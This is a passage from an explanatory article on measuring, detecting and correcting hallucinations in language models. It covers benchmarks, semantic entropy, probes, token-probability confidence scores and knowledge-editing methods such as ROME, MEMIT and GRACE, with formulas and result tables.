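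The tests also measure different abilities. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against a simulated world whose true state the testers know. On its hardest grid tasks, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate at 15.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 17.8%. But o3 scored only 36.2% on the FACTS document test, the second-lowest score of the 15 models. A model can therefore be good at keeping track of a small world and bad at staying within a long document, even though both seem to be forms of faithfulness to the prompt.

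A model's hallucination rate can also depend on its reasoning setting. GPT-5.2's rate on HalluHard's legal questions was 46.4% without reasoning and 25.7% with the most reasoning, but it was higher at the medium setting (33.5%) than at the low one (28.8%). The amount of reasoning made almost no difference for Opus 4.5. A ranking that lists only model names can therefore change with a setting the reader never sees. Someone choosing a model would do better to find the test closest to their own use and ignore the overall order.

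### Semantic entropy

A benchmark gives an average over many questions, but a user with one answer about PGGB wants to know whether that answer is false, and has no answer key. The most studied approach is to ask the model the same question again and check whether its answer stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy, which measures how much the repeated answers differ in meaning, to detect confabulations.

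The program samples several answers to the same question, typically ten. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer despite the different words. If group $k$ has probability $P_k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k P_k \ln P_k$$

In the simplest version, $P_k$ is the share of samples in the group. Another version uses the probabilities the model assigned to the answers. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

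If ten sampled answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2 by meaning, the entropy is $-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2)$, or 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, if each had a different meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. Grouping answers by meaning therefore helps a good deal, but it still misorders about one in five pairs of a wrong and a right answer.

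Entropy measures disagreement, which is related to error but not the same thing:

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | Share of undesired answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, and right | 0 | 0 |
| All the same, and wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Groups of 5, 3 and 2, with the largest right | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| Groups of 5, 3 and 2, all wrong | 1.03 | 1 |
| Ten different answers, all acceptable | 2.30 | 0 |

The second row is the serious problem. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it ten times, so its entropy is the same as for a correct answer it repeats just as consistently. The last row is a false alarm, which could come from a request such as "Name a city in France".

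### SelfCheckGPT, probes and token probabilities

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to longer texts. The program generates up to 20 more responses to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original response with them. The best-performing version uses a language model to check whether each extra response supports the sentence. If 14 of 20 responses don't support it, the sentence scores 0.7.

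They tested it on the 238 GPT-3 biographies that Hartvigsen and colleagues later used for GRACE. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector ranks false sentences above true ones. This version scored 93.4, and GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83.2. Both scores are less impressive than they look, because 73% of the sentences contained an error and a random ranking would have scored 73. These scores can't be compared with an AUROC, for which a random ranking always gives 0.5.

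Both methods need many extra responses, but a probe needs only one response. It is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that reads the response's feature vectors and estimates whether the response is true. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported that their probes sorted true statements from false ones with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. In 2025, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still generating its response. On long responses from Llama 3.3 70B, their probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

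Probes can in principle catch errors that a model repeats every time, because they don't depend on disagreement between samples. But they may not work on new subjects, as with the classifiers that Vaddi and Vaddi tested. Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

The labels are expensive too, because someone has to know the right answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, use only the probabilities that the model gave its own tokens. If an answer to question $q$ has $m$ tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_m$, its confidence score is

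$$s(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})$$

which is the average log-probability of a token, given the question and the tokens before it. Across six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the score separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.86. That is in the same range as semantic entropy and needs one response instead of ten, but the models and questions were different, so it doesn't show that the simpler method is as good.

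Asaria and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to reply "I'm not sure" to the training questions with the lowest scores and to keep its own answer to the rest. For comparison, they trained other copies to abstain on questions the model had got wrong. On a test of 700 questions, there was no statistically detectable difference between the two approaches for any of the six models. This is encouraging for anyone without labels, although a larger test might reveal a difference.

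Here, the hallucination rate is the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 44.5% to 16.4% after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model answered only 38% of the questions. Per 100 questions, it gave about 6 wrong answers and 32 right ones. If the original model answered everything, it gave about 44 wrong answers and 56 right ones, so the training removed 38 wrong answers but also 24 right ones.

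Wrong answers given with high confidence remain the main gap. Asaria and colleagues write that these made up 36% of all items. This must refer to a setting where the models abstained less, since wrong answers were at most about 7% of all questions for any model in the comparison above. Fine-tuning on the score leaves these errors in place and even trains the model to repeat them.

### Could a detector find hallucinating prompts?

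An engineer who wants to edit a model could run a detector over thousands of users' prompts to find candidates. Anyone who can edit the weights can also read the model's internal activity, so the engineer can use all of these methods.

How useful a detector is depends on how common failures are. Suppose it catches 70% of the failing prompts and wrongly flags 30% of the others, which is roughly what an AUROC a little below 0.8 allows. If 5% of 10,000 prompts fail, it flags 350 of the 500 failing prompts and 2,850 good ones, so only about 11% of the flagged prompts are real failures. If the prompts are harder and 40% fail, it flags 2,800 failing prompts and 1,800 good ones, so about 61% are real failures. A detector is more useful for sorting a list of obscure questions than for searching ordinary traffic.

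Repeated sampling is also worst at finding the prompts that most obviously need editing. It easily finds a prompt that produces a different guess each time, but a prompt that produces the same false answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0 despite a failure rate of 1. A probe might detect this consistent error, but it would need training on similar examples. When an outside reference exists, it is better to check outputs against it, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues did with the official Python package index.

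Detectors of this kind look for false answers, but an undesired output isn't always false. Semantic entropy won't reveal that a model ignored a request for a table, or that it consistently refuses a harmless question. It also doesn't supply a target output. The engineer could look up the right answer to each flagged question, or use "I don't know" as the target for all of them. In the example with 10,000 ordinary prompts, using "I don't know" would replace 350 bad answers, but also 2,850 good ones.

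## Does correcting one prompt correct the underlying error?

An engineer with a failing prompt might want to correct the model's response to that exact prompt, its answers about the same fact however a user asks for it, or its habit of answering without knowledge. Making one of these corrections doesn't necessarily achieve the next.

*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that still names Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI, although Jakub Pachocki took over the post in 2024. If an edit corrects the fact, all the answers below should be correct.

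| Form | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI? | Ilya Sutskever | Jakub Pachocki |
| Reworded | Who holds the post of chief scientist at OpenAI? | Ilya Sutskever | Jakub Pachocki |
| Reversed | Which company has Jakub Pachocki as its chief scientist? | Another company, or none | OpenAI |
| Step in a longer question | In which country was OpenAI's chief scientist born? | Russia | Poland |
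| Side effect | Who is the CEO of OpenAI? | The CEO's name | No change |

A stealth edit attempts only the direct question. ROME and MEMIT try to change the fact.

### How ROME and MEMIT change a stored fact

ROME came from research into where a model retrieves facts. For *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the researchers ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL. They then added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Keeping the noise, they restored one feature vector at a time. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from feed-forward layers, which suggested that these layers look up a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of its name.

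ROME therefore treats the output weights of one feed-forward layer as a memory. These weights form a matrix $W$, which multiplies a list of neuron activities $k$, the key, to give a value $Wk$ that the layer adds to the feature vector. For the OpenAI example, the edit has three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts ending in "OpenAI" and average the keys at the last token to get $k_*$.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Jakub Pachocki", while keeping its predictions after "OpenAI is a" close to what they were.
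3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible.

The formula for the new matrix $\hat{W}$ also gives the effect on any other key $k$:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The fraction is 1 for the edited key, which gets the whole change. If it is 0.2 for another company's name, that name gets a fifth of the change, which might be enough to make the model output Pachocki as that company's chief scientist too. Unlike a stealth edit, ROME has no threshold to prevent this.

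The key also comes mainly from the subject, not from what the user asks about it. A question about OpenAI's CEO produces nearly the same key, so the layer adds nearly the same change, and the later layers have to pick out the right property. The subject of the reversed question is Pachocki. The edit never targeted his key, so an engineer has to make a second edit to correct that answer.

MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once. It spreads each change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8, and in each one it looks for the weights that minimise

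$$\sum_{\text{old}} \lVert Wk_i - m_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{\text{new}} \lVert Wk_i - m_i \rVert^2$$

where $m_i$ is the value that key $k_i$ should produce. ROME forces the new fact to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts small errors on both old and new facts. Nobody has a list of the old keys, so MEMIT estimates their overall pattern from sample text.

Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 ZsRE facts into GPT-J this way. The model then gave the expected answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of rewordings. On CounterFact, they also checked similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same. GPT-J gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one for 83.5% of these before the edits and 73.7% afterwards.

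### HalluEditBench

Those tests don't show whether an edit can correct a model's own errors. Huang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B scored between 37% and 61% on three popular editing datasets before any editing, so a high score afterwards partly reflects questions the model could already answer correctly.

HalluEditBench tests methods for correcting a model's factual errors. The errors come from questions based on Wikidata facts that the model answered wrongly, with about 2,000 sampled for each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The seven methods tested were ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, three kinds of fine-tuning, and in-context editing, which puts the correct fact in the prompt.

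Before editing, every model scored zero on the direct questions. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that had scored nearly 100% on the older datasets, corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama 2 and Mistral. GRACE and in-context editing generally did best, followed by the fine-tuning method LoRA, then ROME and MEMIT.

GRACE's success didn't carry over to other forms of the question, including rewordings, reversals, multiple choice and yes-or-no questions. On average, it scored lower on these than the unedited model. Of the other methods, only in-context editing helped more than slightly, and some did harm. The unedited models scored above zero on these forms, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that hallucination depends on how a question is asked. They are probably right, but a model can also answer yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing.

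Questions with two to six steps were harder still. Most methods left the models less accurate than before editing, and in-context editing improved accuracy marginally at best. An edited model might name Pachocki as chief scientist but still say the chief scientist was born in Russia.

To test for side effects, Huang and colleagues asked about another property of the same subject, such as OpenAI's CEO. On Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and in-context editing left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged. This test is demanding for ROME and MEMIT because their keys depend heavily on the subject. Also, a changed answer isn't necessarily worse.

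They also told the models up to ten times that the corrected answer was wrong. Llama 3 and Mistral mostly kept giving the corrected answer after edits with ROME and MEMIT, but often stopped giving it after edits with GRACE and in-context editing. Llama 2 failed to keep its corrections under any method. No method did well on all five tests.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes another weakness, found in models edited with statements about Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. Adding "not" to the test prompt made little difference to the answer. Adding it to the edit itself also made little difference, which suggests that the edits linked a name to an answer regardless of the rest of the sentence. Unedited models also overlook "not" at times, as in the question about Einstein and relativity, so editing may not cause all of these failures.

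### What happens when the model writes freely

Yang and colleagues traced much of the gap between published results and their own 38.5% to how researchers score edits. In the usual test, called teacher forcing, the software supplies the correct earlier tokens as the model answers. If an edited model starts its answer with "Ilya", the software replaces that with "Jakub" and checks whether "Pachocki" comes next. The test also cuts off the answer at the target's length, so it doesn't show what the model would have written next.

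They changed these conditions one by one for 3,000 questions on Llama 3 8B, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, scored by matching tokens | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Another model also judges the answer | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% |
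| The answer also runs to its natural end | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% |
| A task instruction also precedes the question | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% |

The largest drop by far comes from letting the model continue its answer. The edited models often gave the target and then repeated it or added something false. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then wrote his name again and again. The edit had worked in that the right name came first, but the response as a whole was poor.

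The last row shows how easily a narrow edit can fail to apply. The instruction helped the other methods by making the model stop sooner, but GRACE's success fell to zero, probably because the instruction moved the feature vector away from the stored key.

### Using a corrected fact in a longer question

A model asked where OpenAI's chief scientist was born has to recall that the chief scientist is Pachocki, and then that Pachocki was born in Poland. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested this kind of question on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new fact 97–100% of the time but answered only about 30% of 213 two-step questions correctly. With their original facts, they had answered 51–54% of the same questions correctly, so the edit wasn't the only source of error.

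Shi tested whether the failure came from an inability to reason with new facts by replacing a single feature vector. In our example, this would mean replacing the vector for the phrase "OpenAI's chief scientist" with the one the original model produces when it reads Pachocki's name. In Qwen2.5, the replacement raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from 21–28% to 54–55%, so the second step evidently still worked. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output the new name, but had not changed how the middle layers represented the phrase.

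Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a training penalty that pulls this representation towards the new name. Models edited this way answered 62–71% of the two-step questions correctly. But the edited Qwen2.5 got only 66% right of the facts it had known about similar subjects. That is better than the 42% after ordinary fine-tuning, but still a lot of damage for one correction. Each test case also used a separate copy of the model, so the results don't show what would happen after thousands of edits to the same model.

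Models that reason before answering could avoid the problem by writing "Pachocki" first and continuing from there. *EngramEdit* (2026), which stores facts in a separate memory, reports nearly three times the accuracy of the best rival method on multi-step questions when the model reasons step by step. But *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that edited reasoning models could start with the right token and then reason their way back to the outdated fact, or invent an explanation to reconcile the two.

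### The damage from many edits

A company would discover many errors over time and have to correct them. Yang and colleagues found that six methods had an average success rate of about 9% after 1,000 edits made one at a time. FT-M did best at 40.5%, but it also changed most answers to unrelated questions. GRACE changed none of those answers but corrected only about 2% of the errors.

Part of the reason is that later edits overwrite earlier ones. When MEMIT makes edits one at a time, it is designed to preserve what the model learned in pretraining but not the facts from earlier edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves upper limits on how far the weights can drift. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits. For methods that take earlier edits into account, such as AlphaEdit, it grows logarithmically.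 For methods that calculate all the edits together, it doesn't grow.

On Llama 3 8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 successive edits, while a single batch of 10,000 edits still worked. Liu and colleagues then derived an update that adds one fact at a time and, apart from rounding errors, produces the same weights as the batch. This removes an obstacle to successive editing, but the results can't be better than those of the batch version. In Yang and colleagues' free-response test, MEMIT scored below 30% even when it made all 1,000 edits at once.

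Ren and colleagues offer a geometric reason why small edits can do so much damage. A model's feature vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If $c_k$ is the change that an edit makes in direction $k$, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the vectors in that direction across $n$ inputs, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

A change that would be negligible in most directions can be large relative to $\sigma_k$ in a direction where $\sigma_k is tiny. Larger relative changes correlated with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but the correlations for AlphaEdit were not statistically significant. Ren and colleagues call the theory a hypothesis.

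Ordinary benchmarks can miss the damage from editing. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) describes a model whose score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was the same after 1,000 edits as before. But on facts that nobody had edited, the model had become much worse at judging when to believe a document that contradicted what it had learned. Its error on this measure was twenty times that of a model with random changes of the same size.

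Some newer methods remain stable through many more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, over 20,000 edits, and attributes their stability to a step that rescales each update using statistics from earlier ones. Without this step, performance collapsed immediately. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) edit only a sparse set of components involved in recalling a fact, and report that general knowledge and mathematics scores held up after 3,000 edits. These results suggest that repeated editing doesn't have to ruin a model, but they don't settle whether users get the corrected fact however they ask the question.

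### Narrow or broad?

Ren and colleagues compared methods on a reasoning model, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. These are the scores out of 100 after a sequence of ZsRE edits, with another model judging free responses.

| Method | Direct question | Reworded | Unrelated facts | Reasoning from the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
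| GRACE | 38 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.6 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

GRACE did not harm answers about unrelated facts, but it also did not improve answers to reworded questions. AlphaEdit corrected answers to many reworded questions but roughly halved an already poor score on unrelated facts. *ALOE* (2026), a newer narrow method, removes most of GRACE's weakness on the direct question. Its edits succeeded 95.5–99.9% of the time and left at least 98.1% of unrelated responses unchanged, but it corrected answers to only 22–47% of reworded questions.

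A narrow edit has the advantage that an engineer knows roughly what it will do. Sutton and colleagues can bound how often their detector responds by mistake, and can undo a correction by deleting its neuron. A broad edit is harder to undo after later edits have been made. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) needed a separate round of optimisation to reverse one chosen edit. A narrow edit makes sense when many users send the same text, for instance by pressing a button in an app. It is a poor way to correct the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, because people will ask about that in many different ways.

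Broad edits suit such facts better, but one example doesn't determine how broad the change should be. If an edit updates OpenAI's chief scientist to Pachocki, it is unclear whether the model's other answers should imply that Sutskever has left the company or only that he has changed jobs. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) points out that many different models would fit the same edit, that the editing algorithm determines which one results, and that researchers poorly understand which models it tends to produce.

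Retraining and prompting avoid some of these problems. Retraining on text that describes Pachocki's appointment in many ways could teach the fact more thoroughly, but it takes far more compute than an edit and may introduce new errors. Putting the fact in the prompt is easy to do and undo. In the table, SCR, which retrieves relevant facts from a store and adds them to the prompt, scores far higher than every edit. But retrieval and longer prompts slow down every answer, the system has to find the right fact each time, and a user can more easily get the model to contradict the fact. For a fact that changes every few years, the prompt seems the better place. Weight edits make more sense when the model has to run without a retrieval system, or when speed matters a great deal.

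### What an edit reveals about the original error

A successful edit reveals little about why the model was wrong. ROME made GPT-2 XL favour a false answer over the true one in essentially all of 7,500 CounterFact tests. If the method can replace a fact the model has learned with a false one, its success with "Jakub Pachocki" doesn't show whether the model had no training examples of him in this role, had too few, or had learned the fact but favoured Sutskever because older text mentions him more often.

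A successful edit also doesn't show where the error was, because a change in one layer can make up for a fault in another. ROME's edits worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, which matched the results of the noise experiment. The researchers took this as confirmation that those layers store facts. But Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that this kind of experiment is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

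Failures can be more informative if the engineer has also tested the unedited model. If the edited model still answers the reworded question with "Sutskever", the edit was too narrow, but this doesn't show what caused the original error. If the unedited model had already answered the reworded question correctly, it probably had the fact and the first wording failed to retrieve it. Shi's replacement experiment also shows that the second step worked when it received the right input. This explains why the edited fact was hard to use, but not why the model had the wrong fact to begin with.

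To test whether an edit has changed the model's habit of guessing, an engineer would need to ask about other companies whose chief scientists the model doesn't know, and count the abstentions before and after the edit. HalluEditBench has no such test. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* warns that a model will still make up plausible facts after a successful edit. When the researchers used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model also said he invented the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit. Changing the habit would mean changing when the model abstains. That is risky, because in the experiments on Gemma, a strong enough intervention made the model decline questions about well-known names as well.
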